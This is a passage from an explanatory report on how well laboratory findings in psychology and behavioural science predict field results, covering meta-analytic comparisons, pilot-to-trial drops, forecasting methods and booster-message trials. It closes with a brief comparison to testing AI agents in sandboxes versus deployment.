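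The difference between two and four could be due to chance. But Mitchell also found that the gaps between laboratory and field effects cluster more tightly around zero in I-O psychology, and that its small effects predicted field results better than social psychology's small effects did. I-O effects therefore seem to differ less between laboratory and field, and they are also further from zero in the laboratory.

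### When a reversal matters

For someone who wants to apply a finding, the wrong sign is usually worse than the wrong size. An employer who overestimates the benefit of a training course wastes some money, but if the course lowers performance, extending it to more staff does more damage. Mitchell notes that William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, in their 2002 book on experimental design, put more weight on whether an effect keeps its direction than on whether it keeps its size. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell called for more field studies because of the "nontrivial chance the lab will point us in the wrong direction".

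Many reversals would do little harm, however. A laboratory effect of 0.07 is too small to justify choosing leaders by sex, so it matters little if the field effect is −0.03. By the same rough calculation as before, 29% of laboratory effects of r = 0.10 would reverse in the field, but only about 13% would reach −0.10 or worse. An agency deciding on a programme therefore needs to know how likely it is to cause meaningful harm, which a count of reversals doesn't show.

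A reversal can be harmless to a theory, or even support it. Where Mook's defence of artificial experiments applies, the field result is irrelevant. The social-role account of helping implies that the sex difference should change direction when the kind of help changes, so a difference that stayed the same in every situation would count against it.

Suppose a theory says that flattery makes people more favourable, without mentioning motives or transparency. If flattery reliably backfired at work, the theory would be wrong about one of the main places where people use it. Mitchell accepts that psychologists often study minimal, manageable versions of an influence to learn how it works, but thinks this is justified only if it eventually produces theories that predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

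## Which features predict agreement

Mitchell's compilation suggests that agreement between laboratory and field effects varies with the subfield, the topic and the size of the laboratory effect, and not only by chance. If so, the overall correlation of about 0.7 is not a fair guide to every new laboratory result. Some of these differences reflect how well laboratory studies predict field effects, and others come from the statistical properties of correlations.

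### Subfield and topic

Mitchell grouped the pairs by PsycINFO subject code. The table shows the four groups with more than ten pairs. The intervals for I-O and social psychology are Mitchell's, and the other two are calculated from the number of pairs.

| Subfield | Pairs | Lab-field correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-O psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
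| Statistics and methods | 19 | 0.61 | 0.22 to 0.83 |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

The correlation for social psychology excludes one outlying pair, on distance and group boundaries. Including that pair, one of 81, lowers the correlation by nearly half, to 0.29 (0.08 to 0.48). Without the I-O pairs, the correlation across all the other subfields is 0.55, so the overall figure depends heavily on research on work. Mitchell said in the Association for Psychological Science's summary that I-O psychology "led the pack by a long shot", but the correlation for the personality pairs was nearly as high.

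The gap between I-O and social psychology is smaller under two alternatives to PsycINFO's classification of the pairs. Under Mitchell's classification, the correlation is 0.82 for I-O and 0.60 for social psychology. When each pair is assigned to the subfield of its meta-analysis's first author, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.53. Chance alone would still rarely produce gaps this large, at least if the pairs were independent.

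With both effects expressed as r, the regression lines predict a field effect of 0.819 × laboratory effect + 0.02 in I-O psychology and 0.522 × laboratory effect + 0.087 in social psychology. The lines cross at a laboratory effect of about 0.23, where both predict a field effect of 0.21. At a laboratory effect of 0.50, the predictions are 0.43 in I-O psychology and 0.35 in social psychology. For laboratory effects of ordinary size, the predictions are therefore similar in both subfields, but they are less dependable in social psychology because the pairs of laboratory and field effects scatter more widely around the line.

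Agreement also varies between topics within a subfield. For several topics, the table gives the correlation between laboratory and field effects and the standard deviation of their differences. Some topics come from PsycINFO's codes and others from Mitchell's own grouping, so a pair can count towards more than one row.

| Topic | Pairs | Lab-field correlation | Standard deviation of differences |
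| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organizational behaviour | 18 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Personnel management, selection and training | 14 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Personality traits | 20 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Performance evaluation | 21 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Leadership | 18 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Aggression | 17 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Groups | 43 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Gender differences | 22 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Gender differences have by far the lowest correlation between laboratory and field effects, but the two are no further apart than for personality traits and are closer than for leadership. Mitchell suspects that small effects explain the low correlation, as they did for the sex differences in the 1999 compilation.

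Gender research doesn't explain social psychology's weaker showing either. Leaving it out raises that subfield's correlation only from 0.53 to 0.56.

### Why large effects correlate better

The lab-field correlation in Mitchell's data is 0.47 (0.31 to 0.60) for laboratory effects up to r = 0.20, 0.56 (0.37 to 0.71) for those between 0.20 and 0.40, and 0.83 (0.70 to 0.91) for larger ones. It's tempting to conclude that laboratories measure large effects more accurately. But a correlation also rises when the effects in a group are more spread out. If L is the standard deviation of the laboratory effects, and field effects scatter around them with a standard deviation of s, then

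correlation = L / √(L² + s²)

The correlation between laboratory and field effects can vary with the spread of the effects, even when the typical gap between the two stays the same. Suppose that gap, s, is 0.18 for effects of every size. Small laboratory effects spread evenly between −0.20 and 0.20 have a standard deviation, L, of about 0.12, which gives a correlation of 0.54. Large effects spread evenly between 0.40 and 1.00 have an L of about 0.17, which gives a correlation of 0.69. If the original researchers had reversed the scoring for one in ten of those large relations, making both the laboratory and field effects negative, the wider spread would raise the correlation to 0.93.

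A large laboratory effect is good evidence about the direction of the field effect, because large effects rarely change sign. But the correlations alone do not show that laboratory studies estimate the size of large effects more accurately than the size of small ones.

### A less flattering result for research on work

Laboratory and field effects agree much less well in the 203 work-related pairs that Vanhove and Harms compiled than in Mitchell's I-O pairs. In the newer set, the two correlate at 0.61, with an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.69, which overlaps the interval for social psychology. The field effects in that set are also smaller than Mitchell's I-O line would predict. They averaged 0.14 when the laboratory effects averaged 0.25, whereas the line predicts a field effect of 0.22 for a laboratory effect of that size.

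Classification explains part of the difference, since Mitchell's I-O correlation is 0.82 under two of the three ways of sorting the pairs. A narrower spread of effects could explain some of the rest, since Mitchell's I-O set had many large effects (21 of 72). It probably doesn't explain all of it, because by the formula for range restriction, the laboratory effects would have to be only 54% as spread out for a correlation of 0.82 to fall to 0.61.

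Scoring could also explain the difference. If Vanhove and Harms made every laboratory effect positive and Mitchell kept the original signs, the two compilations could differ in this way even if they used the same pairs. Recoding the 1999 data produced this kind of difference without changing the pairs.

The relations each collection includes may also matter. Vanhove and Harms included predictors such as demographic and workplace characteristics, and lab and field results agreed better for some kinds of predictor than for others. Comparing the two collections pair by pair could test these explanations, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

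Vanhove and Harms also examined which features went with closer agreement, comparing the sizes of effects separately from their order. Sizes were closest when the laboratory studies were correlational, meaning that researchers measured both variables without manipulating either. The table shows which predictors and outcomes had the closest agreement on each measure, with illustrative examples in brackets.

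| Variable | Among the closest in size | Among the closest in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor: psychological state (mood) | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor: psychological trait (conscientiousness) | Yes | No |
| Predictor: workplace characteristic (freedom to plan one's work) | No | Yes |
| Predictor: demographic characteristic (age) | No | No |
| Outcome: attitude (job satisfaction) | Yes | Yes |
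| Outcome: decision (whom to hire) | No | Yes |

The effects of workplace characteristics can rank in the same order in the laboratory and the field even when their sizes differ. An experimenter can give one group complete freedom to plan a task and another group none, while real jobs differ less sharply. If laboratory contrasts are usually stronger than those in the field, most laboratory effects will be too large, but the characteristics that matter most in the field may still have the largest effects in the laboratory. For traits, the sizes could agree while the order differs if all the effects were of similar size, because small errors would then be enough to change the order.

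Laboratory and field effects on attitudes agreed well on both measures, perhaps because researchers can use the same questionnaire in a laboratory and an office. However, a shared questionnaire can also produce agreement by introducing the same bias in both settings. Performance is harder to match, since solving puzzles for half an hour is different from doing a job for a year. Correlational laboratory studies also matched field results closely, but the same confounder may affect both settings.

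### Explaining the I-O result

The result from Vanhove and Harms makes it less certain that research on work has any general advantage. If it does, effect size does not fully explain it. In Mitchell's data, the lab-field correlation for small effects was 0.53 in I-O psychology and 0.30 in social psychology. For medium effects, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.57. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but both favour I-O psychology.

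Mitchell suggests that laboratory and field results may agree more in I-O psychology because I-O psychologists have traditionally distrusted laboratory studies. Reviewers and editors may therefore press researchers to show that their results apply to real workplaces, whereas reviewers in a field that trusts the laboratory may concentrate on internal validity. Mitchell points to aggression researchers, who have faced similar doubts for decades and whose results held up better than those on some other topics in social psychology.

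The evidence on aggression is weak. Under PsycINFO's codes, the 14 pairs on aggression and related behaviour correlate at 0.68, with an interval of about 0.23 to 0.89, which easily includes the figure for social psychology as a whole. In leadership research, the correlation was 0.63 for ten pairs from meta-analyses by I-O psychologists and 0.93 for seven pairs from meta-analyses by social psychologists, the opposite of what we would expect if I-O culture produced better laboratory studies. But this gap could also be due to chance, and the person who wrote a meta-analysis often did not run the experiments in it.

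Industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists may also choose safer topics, because as applied researchers they can leave the early trial and error to others and study the effects that survive. The many large effects in I-O psychology fit this explanation. A proper test would follow effects from basic research and check whether those that I-O psychologists adopted were already more robust than those they ignored.

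A third possible reason is that I-O laboratory tasks, such as rating a job applicant, resemble what people do at work. Mitchell doubts that work is any easier to study in a laboratory than other social behaviour, since both subfields deal with complex social settings. The topic results give this doubt some support, because performance evaluation should be among the easiest parts of work to imitate, yet it had the lowest correlation of the three I-O topics in the table. A mock evaluation, like a mock interview, has no consequences for the person judging.

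None of the three explanations has been tested directly. The strong correlation for personality research counts against all three as general explanations of high agreement, because personality psychology is neither mainly applied nor mainly about work. The explanations are hard to separate because a sceptical researcher might also choose robust topics and realistic tasks.

### Four ways a pair of studies can differ

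The labels "laboratory" and "field" each cover several features, so we can't tell from a difference between two subfields which feature caused it. Coppock and Green sort the features into four dimensions, following earlier work by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

First, the subjects may differ between the laboratory and the field, and people of different ages, incomes or education levels may respond differently to the same treatment. One remedy is to recruit a single group and randomly assign its members to the laboratory or the field experiment. Only one of the 12 pairings, on how newspapers affect political knowledge and attitudes, came close to this. Even there, different kinds of people may have agreed to take part in the two experiments.

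Studies can use the same name for very different treatments. For example, researchers have tested pressure to follow social norms with a postcard reminding people that voting records are public, notes on doors about saving energy, and a laboratory game in which others can see how much a player gives away. Whether these count as the same treatment depends on the theory, which may itself leave out an important distinction, such as the one between what most people do and what people ought to do.

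Context means the circumstances in which people receive the treatment. Someone watching a political advertisement in a laboratory can't change the channel or check email, and usually knows that researchers are interested in the response.

Laboratory and field effects can differ because the studies measure different outcomes, even when the treatment works in the same way. In some laboratory elections, participants vote by spending a token that is worth money. A message about civic duty might raise turnout in a real election but have no effect on whether participants spend their tokens, because spending a token doesn't feel like a duty.

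Coppock and Green invented eight pairs of experiments to show the effect of missing results, and the same pairs illustrate how to separate these dimensions. Each pair combines one of two groups of people (A or B), one of two versions of a treatment and one of two outcomes (money or effort). Running every combination in both the lab and the field takes 16 experiments. Comparing averages across them shows that the effect is 2 units larger for group A, 1 unit larger for the first version of the treatment, 1 unit larger for effort, and 1 unit larger in the field.

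Averages do not fully describe agreement, because the field effect minus the laboratory effect ranges from −3.5 to 4 across the eight pairs. For group A, the average effect is 2.5 in the laboratory and 2.6 in the field, so the settings agree well on average. For group B, the average is −0.4 in the laboratory and 1.5 in the field. The choice of people therefore changes both the size of the effect and how well the settings agree. A researcher could easily find the difference in effect size without testing whether agreement also differs.

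Real comparisons rarely include more than one or two of the 16 cells. Suppose one team runs the laboratory experiment from pair 1, with group A, the first version of the treatment and money as the outcome. Another team runs the field experiment from pair 8, with group B, the second version and effort as the outcome. Both find an effect of 2, so their results agree perfectly, even though changing only the setting would have given the first team a field effect of 0.5 and the second a laboratory effect of −2.

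In Coppock and Green's 12 pairings of laboratory and field studies, seven of the laboratory experiments used undergraduates, and six used an abstract version of a real situation, such as exchanging tokens in place of splitting a restaurant bill. Coppock and Green judged the collection too sparse to show how each dimension affects agreement. Averages over dozens of studies cannot separate the effects of these dimensions either.

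### From pilot study to larger trial

Health researchers have also recorded what changed between two tests of the same programme. They often run a small pilot study before a larger trial, and the pilot may have advantages that the trial can't reproduce, such as sessions led by the programme's inventor.

Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 pairs of a pilot study and a larger trial on childhood obesity and related behaviour, including diet and exercise. Three reviewers checked each pair for nine features that could make the pilot misleading. Four were associated with a clearly smaller effect in the larger trial.

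| What differed between pilot and trial | Pairs affected | Associated drop, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who delivered the programme | 19 | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| How long it lasted | 15 | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| How much support staff received | 13 | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.64 |
| How researchers measured the outcome | 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |

These are large drops for programmes of this kind, and a change of setting does not explain them in any of the 39 pairs. Some of what compilers call a laboratory-field gap may also come from who gives the treatment and how carefully they give it.

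The four drops cannot be summed, because the features tend to change together. Beets and colleagues describe an Australian school programme that went from 19 lessons over ten months to six lessons over seven weeks. It also switched from a specialist physical education teacher to ordinary class teachers, and from objective measurements to self-reports. If the second version works less well, we cannot tell from this pair which change was responsible.

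Selection also makes pilots look better than the trials that follow, since researchers usually go ahead with programmes whose pilots went well. A later study by Ioannidis, Beets and colleagues compared 114 pairs of pilots and larger trials on adult obesity. The effect fell by an average of 0.41 standard deviations when a feature was present in the pilot but absent from the larger trial, and by 0.15 when it was absent from both. Taking 0.15 as a rough baseline for luck and everything else leaves about 0.26 for the loss of the feature.

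The contrast was weaker outside obesity research. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* covers programmes on smoking, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections, with 47 pairs in the analysis. The average drop was 0.38 in pairs that lost a feature and 0.24 in pairs that did not, a difference of 0.14. Nobody assigned these features at random, so the difference may partly reflect pilots that were unusual in other ways. But coding features pair by pair takes little work, and researchers who compile laboratory and field effects could do it too.

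### The same experiment with different people

Another way to isolate a dimension is to vary the participants while keeping the treatment and outcome fixed. In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) gave identical questionnaires to a group of students at a European university and to ten online panels, which are pools of people who answer surveys, usually for pay. The five studies included over 11,000 people.

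Two of the experiments produced opposite patterns. One used a question about organ donation to test the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. The other tested framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes of a disease are described as lives saved or as deaths. The table compares two panels that academics often use. Attentiveness and experience with each experiment are in standard deviations from the average respondent.

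| Panel | Default effect (d) | Framing effect (d) | Attentiveness | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTurk | 0.76 | 0.31 | −0.23 | 1.33 |
| Prolific | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Neither panel is better across the board. A researcher using MTurk would think defaults were much more powerful than framing, and one using Prolific would think the opposite. This result held in the first study without the people who failed attention checks, and again in a second study with 1,057 new respondents.

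Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues explain the reversal with moderators that most researchers don't measure. Attentive people showed a smaller default effect and a larger framing effect, while people who had seen the experiment before showed the opposite. MTurk respondents were less attentive and far more experienced, so the default effect should be larger and the framing effect smaller on MTurk than in the other panel. The researchers also measured fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to solve new problems) and crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge).

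The four moderators explained only part of the variation. In the first study, including them reduced the differences between panels in average answers by 58%, but the differences in treatment effects by only 29%. The 29% is more relevant here because this report is about effect sizes. In later studies with better measures, the reductions were 68% and 80%, but these figures combine both kinds of difference.

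The causal claim is also limited because the researchers measured attentiveness by how long people took over each experiment, and slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways. The published version, *Exposing omitted moderators* (2024), restricts its conclusion to "many text-based interventions". The effect of a change in pay or a new manager may depend on different traits. Nobody in these studies was shopping or working at an ordinary job, so the results concern differences between participants and do not directly test effects in the field.

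Researchers still disagree about how much participants matter in general. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) compared how much effect sizes vary across populations, experimental designs and analyses. They used 70 multi-laboratory replication projects, 11 projects that tested the same question with different designs, and five in which different analysts worked on the same data. Variation was fairly small between populations but large between designs and between analyses. They advise caution because there were few design and analysis projects and the estimates were very uncertain.

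*Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson, 2025) disputes the finding on populations. As its title implies, similar samples can't show how much people in general differ. Both sides may be right about their own data, since effects may vary little between similar samples and much more between panels that differ in attention and experience. Laboratory and field samples often differ a great deal, so they are probably more like those panels.

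The finding on designs may matter even more for matched pairs. If two experiments on the same question often disagree when only their designs differ, some of the disagreement between laboratory and field effects would occur even if the setting stayed the same. Comparing each laboratory effect with both the field effect and a second laboratory effect from a different design would show how much.

### How strong the support is for each feature

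| Feature | Evidence | Strength of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large laboratory effect | Correlation of 0.83 for large effects and 0.47 for small ones in Mitchell's data | Strong for direction; weak for accuracy of size, since spread raises the correlation |
| I-O rather than social psychology | 0.89 against 0.53 in Mitchell's data; 0.61 for work-related pairs in Vanhove and Harms | Mixed |
| Topic within a subfield | Correlations from 0.28 to 0.97 in Mitchell's data | Weak for most topics, with few pairs each |
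| Psychological states as predictors, attitudes as outcomes | Closer in both size and order in Vanhove and Harms | Moderate, from one compilation |
| Correlational laboratory design | Closer in size in Vanhove and Harms | Moderate for matching sizes; weak for causal effects |
| Sceptical culture, robust topics or work-like tasks | Suggestions and indirect comparisons | Untested |
| Same delivery, support and duration | Smaller drops from pilot to trial in Beets and colleagues, Ioannidis and colleagues and *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* | Moderate for health programmes; untested for laboratory-field pairs |
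| Similar attentiveness and experience among participants | Effects differed across panels in Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues | Strong that effects vary with participants; moderate for these causes; untested in the field |

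## Forecasting a field effect from a new laboratory result

There appears to be no validated formula for predicting a field effect from a new laboratory finding, but an organization that wants to act on one can use the compilations to make a rough forecast. It first corrects the laboratory estimate for probable inflation and chooses a set of past laboratory-field pairs for comparison (the reference class). It then forecasts the sign and size of the field effect separately, attaches a range, and decides whether a field test is worth its cost.

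### Correcting the laboratory estimate

A single published effect size is probably too large. The median effect in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* shrank by 60% on replication, so a crude correction for a typical published effect is to multiply it by 0.4, which turns 0.30 into 0.12. An effect from a large preregistered study needs much less correction.

A more careful method uses the precision of the study:

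corrected effect = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here m is the average true effect in similar research, τ is the standard deviation of those true effects, and SE is the standard error of the new estimate. If m is 0.10 and τ is 0.12, an estimate of r = 0.30 shrinks to about 0.22 with a sample of 80 people, but only to 0.29 with a sample of 1,000. The formula corrects for chance error but not for the bias that arises when researchers try several analyses and report the best one.

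A forecaster can correct too much for inflation in a laboratory result. The regression lines in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* relate published laboratory averages to published field averages, so they already allow for a typical amount of inflation in a laboratory literature. The forecaster should therefore shrink a new result only to what a meta-analysis of the topic would probably report. Because the lines predict published field averages, an organization's own trial may well show a smaller effect, as the government nudge units' trials did.

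### Forecasts from the fitted lines

The table applies Mitchell's lines for social psychology (0.522 × laboratory effect + 0.087) and I-O psychology (0.819 × laboratory effect + 0.02) to three corrected laboratory effects, all expressed as r. The 95% ranges assume that field effects are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.18, the spread of the laboratory-field differences across the whole collection.

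| Laboratory effect | Social: forecast (range) | Social: chance of a negative field effect | I-O: forecast (range) | I-O: chance of a negative field effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.14 (−0.21 to 0.49) | 22% | 0.10 (−0.25 to 0.45) | 29% |
| 0.30 | 0.24 (−0.11 to 0.60) | 9% | 0.27 (−0.09 to 0.62) | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.70) | 3% | 0.43 (0.08 to 0.78) | 1% |

The social forecast of 0.14 in the first row is 0.77 standard deviations above zero, so a normal distribution centred on it has 22% of its area below zero. The 29% given earlier for effects of 0.10 came from centring the distribution on the laboratory effect instead. The forecasts are useful for predicting sign from about 0.30 upwards, but they are vague about size in every row.

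The spread of 0.18 is approximate. The range should strictly use the scatter around the fitted line, which is about 0.16 by a rough calculation from the published figures. That lowers the 22% to 19%, so one in five is still a fair summary. For I-O psychology, 0.18 is clearly too wide. The table gives a 29% chance of reversal for an effect of 0.10, but at most 7% of the small I-O effects in the collection changed sign. The observed rate is probably the better guide for small I-O effects, although many of those in the collection may have been closer to 0.20 than to 0.10.

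The lines are also uncertain. Including the outlying pair on group boundaries changes the social psychology line to 0.325 × laboratory effect + 0.098, which lowers the forecast for a laboratory effect of 0.50 from 0.35 to 0.26.

More awkwardly, the intercept depends on how the original researchers scored their variables. Suppose a laboratory study finds that men help slightly more than women, with r = 0.10. The social line forecasts 0.14 in the field. Someone else could score the same finding as women helping less, with r = −0.10. The forecast would then be 0.522 × (−0.10) + 0.087 = 0.03, which means that women will help slightly more.

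The intercept is positive because most relations in the collection were scored in a direction that made their field effects positive. It supplies most of the forecast for a small laboratory effect (0.087 of the 0.14). The best remedy would be to score every pair so that the laboratory effect is positive and fit the lines again, which Mitchell's online data would allow. A simpler remedy is to force the line through zero, so that reversing the scoring changes only the sign of the forecast. Judging from the published averages and spread, such a line would have a slope of about three-quarters across all subfields. A laboratory effect of 0.10 would then give a forecast of 0.08 and a chance of reversal of about one in three. The "one in five" chance for small effects therefore depends partly on the arbitrary direction in which relations were scored.

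### Choosing the reference class

Suppose a laboratory experiment finds that a leader's style affects a group's performance, with a corrected effect of r = 0.15. The experiment could count as social psychology or as I-O psychology. This choice hardly changes the predicted size of the field effect, which is 0.17 for social psychology and 0.14 for I-O psychology, but it matters a great deal for predicting the sign.

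| Reference class | Chance that the sign changes |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 14% |
| Social psychology | 26% |
| I-O psychology | 3% (8% under Mitchell's own classification) |
| Leadership | 23% (calculated from a spread of 0.21) |
| Small laboratory effects | 23% |
| Small effects in social psychology | at least 30% |
| Small effects in I-O psychology | at most 7% |

Depending on the reference class, a forecaster can cite a reversal rate of 3% to support the leadership style or 30% to oppose it. Writing down the class before looking up its rate prevents some of this selective citation. Narrower classes resemble the new finding more closely but contain fewer pairs, so their rates are less certain. The 3% comes from two reversals among 71 pairs, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A sensible forecaster might start from the 23% rate for small effects and use judgement to lower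 it to perhaps 15%, because the finding is about work.

Even a well-chosen rate captures little of what makes one finding different from similar ones. Defaults, for example, are among the most reliable nudges. Szaszi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 3.5% of default studies had a negative effect. But they also describe a study of colonoscopy screening in which patients who were mailed a pre-scheduled appointment were less likely to attend than those who had to make their own. A clinic could reasonably have forecast a 3.5% chance of harm, but if it had relied on that forecast without running a trial, it would have discouraged people from cancer screening.

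They compare nudges to a sleeping pill. A pill with the average effect of a nudge might add eight minutes of sleep a night. If its effects varied as much as those of nudges do, it could add up to 108 minutes or take away up to 92, so a patient could not predict from the average whether they would sleep more or less.

Researchers can also ask people to forecast the field effect. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of results from 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well. Expertise in the subject did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident were less accurate. The paper recommends shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with records of accurate forecasts. A shrunken average of several people's forecasts could supplement a base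 rate, because forecasters can consider details of the finding that a base rate leaves out.

### Deciding whether to run a field test

A field test is worth paying for if its result could change the decision. Suppose an employer is considering a practice that costs €100,000, and each 0.01 of field effect is worth €10,000, so the practice breaks even at r = 0.10. With a forecast of 0.14, the employer would expect to gain about €39,000 by going ahead, but would have a 41% chance of losing money.

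A perfect field test would let the employer drop the practice in those cases. The average loss it would prevent, measured in units of r, is

s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)]

where s is the standard deviation of the forecast (0.18), z is the distance from the break-even point to the forecast divided by s, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−z) is the share of the curve below −z. Here z is 0.22 and the result is 0.054, or €54,000. Real tests are imperfect, so the employer should pay rather less than that.

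Now suppose the laboratory effect is 0.50 and comes from I-O psychology, so the forecast is 0.43. The chance of a loss falls to about 3%, and by the same formula, a perfect test is worth only €2,400. The employer might as well adopt the practice and monitor the results. This assumes the worst outcome is wasted money. If a reversal could injure patients, a test would be worth far more.

### Booster messages at UCLA Health

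Three randomized trials in the autumn of 2022 tested similar forecasts. Researchers working with UCLA Health, a large health system in California, sent patients text messages encouraging them to get a new Covid-19 booster. They compared 14 messages with no message, and analysed data from 314,824 patients. They measured whether patients got the booster within four weeks. Among patients sent no message, 12.4% did.

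Each trial drew on a different kind of evidence. The first trial's messages used ideas that had worked in earlier field experiments, such as telling patients to "claim your dose" so they would feel the vaccine was already theirs. Researchers also showed the second trial's messages to 1,774 people in an online experiment and asked how likely they were to get the booster. The third trial reminded patients that they could get a flu shot at the same visit. Before seeing the results, the researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences and 498 laypeople to pick the best of its three messages.

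| Idea | Reason to expect success | Change in uptake, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reminder | Earlier field trials | +1.13 over no message |
| "Claim your dose" | Best message in an earlier trial at UCLA Health | About +0.8 over messages without it |
| Doctors recommend the booster | Field experiment in the Czech Republic | +1.32 over no message |
| Facts about the booster, or praise for earlier vaccination | Raised intentions by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale | −0.12 to +0.30 compared with a simple reminder |
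| Flu shot at the same visit | Chosen by 85% of experts and 93% of laypeople | −0.25 compared with a simple reminder |

The ideas from earlier field experiments did best, though less clearly than the table suggests. The 0.8 figure for "claim your dose" comes from an exploratory comparison across the trials. In the preregistered comparison, adding those words to a doctor's recommendation raised uptake by 0.37 points, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.97. Adding the doctor's recommendation to a message that already had the "claim your dose" wording had no detectable benefit. The recommendation's gain over no message may just be the effect of getting a reminder.

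None of the effects in the last two rows differed detectably from zero. The experts' 85% is only 18 percentage points above the 67% that random guessing would have scored, since two of the three messages mentioned the flu shot. The message that 60% of the experts thought would work best was the only one of the 14 that did not clearly do better than sending no message.

The online experiment may have been right about the direction, since the most favourable of the three estimates behind its row is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.9 percentage points, as large as the apparent benefit of "claim your dose". Its failure is clearer in the size of the effect. The reported statistics imply a rise in intentions of about d = 0.2, or r = 0.10. The forecast from the social psychology line is then a field effect of 0.14, which would mean an increase in uptake of more than nine percentage points,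 at least ten times larger than any actual increase.

The 95% range around that forecast includes the actual result, but it is so wide that it would include almost any result. The government nudge trials were a better reference class, since their average gain of 1.4 points is close to the 1.13 points for the UCLA reminders, although it is easy to pick the right reference class after seeing the result. The comparison is also a hard test of the line, because Mitchell fitted it mostly to studies of quite different topics, and because an online question about intentions is weaker evidence than a laboratory experiment in which people do something.

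### Different experiments, different quantities

The booster trials are natural field experiments, since the patients did not know they were in a study. John List has promoted this method for decades, but in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026) he argues that it cannot replace laboratory experiments, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

List writes the gap between a laboratory effect and the effect in a natural field experiment as a sum:

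laboratory effect − field effect = population + environment + scrutiny + participation

The population term covers differences in who the participants are, the environment term covers artificial tasks, choices and stakes, and the scrutiny term covers the effect of being watched. Participation is a separate term because people who expect to benefit from a treatment are more likely to volunteer for a study of it.

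Two intermediate designs remove some of these terms. An artefactual field experiment puts the relevant people, such as professional bidders, in an artificial setting, which removes the population term. A framed field experiment also gives them their usual task with real stakes, which removes the environment term. A natural field experiment also removes the scrutiny and participation terms.

This approach tells a forecaster more than shrinking every laboratory effect by the same amount. The forecaster can ask which terms are likely to be large for a particular finding, and perhaps run the one intermediate experiment that would measure the most doubtful of them. Scrutiny probably matters little for memory and a lot for generosity. In ordinary laboratory games, 60–80% of people give some of their money to a stranger, but when people had earned the money and were fully anonymous, over 95% gave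 nothing. These figures are levels of giving rather than treatment effects, so an experiment at a sports-card show is more relevant. There, the relation between the price buyers offered and the quality they received changed sharply depending on whether the sellers knew they were in a study.

The terms in this sum can depend on one another. An artificial task may mislead students but not professionals, in which case no single environment term can be subtracted for both groups. List gives the example of professional bidders who overpaid in an unfamiliar laboratory auction but not in one that resembled their usual market.

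In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep participants apart, make sure each gets the right treatment and record what everyone does. These things can go wrong in the field. At UCLA Health, 1.7% of patients never received their message and 0.3% received two. A laboratory experimenter can also arrange the exact conditions that a theory assumes, so a failed prediction counts against the theory itself. When a prediction fails in the field, it may be unclear which step between the treatment and the outcome failed. The field trial of booster messages, for example, could not show on its own whether the facts about the booster failed to persuade patients or persuaded them without getting them to an appointment. The online experiment makes the second explanation more likely, though it used different people.

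In the *Nature* article *Make Science More Reliable*, List (2026) presents generalizability as the next problem for the behavioural sciences after replication, and calls for more studies of people in their daily lives. The blog Conversable Economist recounts one of the article's examples, Scared Straight, a programme that took teenagers at risk of crime to meet prisoners in maximum-security prisons. After a pilot in which 80–90% of the teenagers stayed out of trouble, more than 30 American states ran the programme between 1978 and 2015. It did not work at scale, and in some places crime among teenagers rose.

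This is a good warning against expanding a programme too soon, but a doubtful example of an effect that failed to generalize. The 80–90% is a raw rate, and without knowing how many similar teenagers would have stayed out of trouble anyway, nobody can tell whether the pilot had any effect.

Participants in natural field experiments have not agreed to take part, which raises an ethical objection. Conversable Economist reports that List wants an ethics board to approve such studies in advance and wants the studies to involve only the kinds of choices people make anyway. As chief economist at Walmart, List is now running natural field experiments with more than 6,000 suppliers to learn what encourages them to cut carbon emissions.

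Even a flawless natural field experiment measures the effect only for the people, place and time it covers. List gives the example of a retailer that runs an experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026. Someone who needs to know the effect in Phoenix in 2030 still has to forecast it.

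## AI agents measured both in sandboxes and in deployment

The question of whether laboratory results predict field results also applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside consequences. The sandbox is the equivalent of the laboratory, and deployment, when the agent does real tasks for real users after release, is the equivalent of the field.

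Differences between participants, a problem with matched pairs in psychology, mostly disappear with AI agents because a developer can run the same model in both settings as many times as needed. The population term in List's sum is therefore close to zero, and so is the participation term, because there is no self-selection into the study. Neither is exactly zero, because evaluators often test an early version of a model or switch its safeguards off, and developers tend to release the models whose test results they like. A model that does badly in the sandbox may therefore never have a deployment result to compare.

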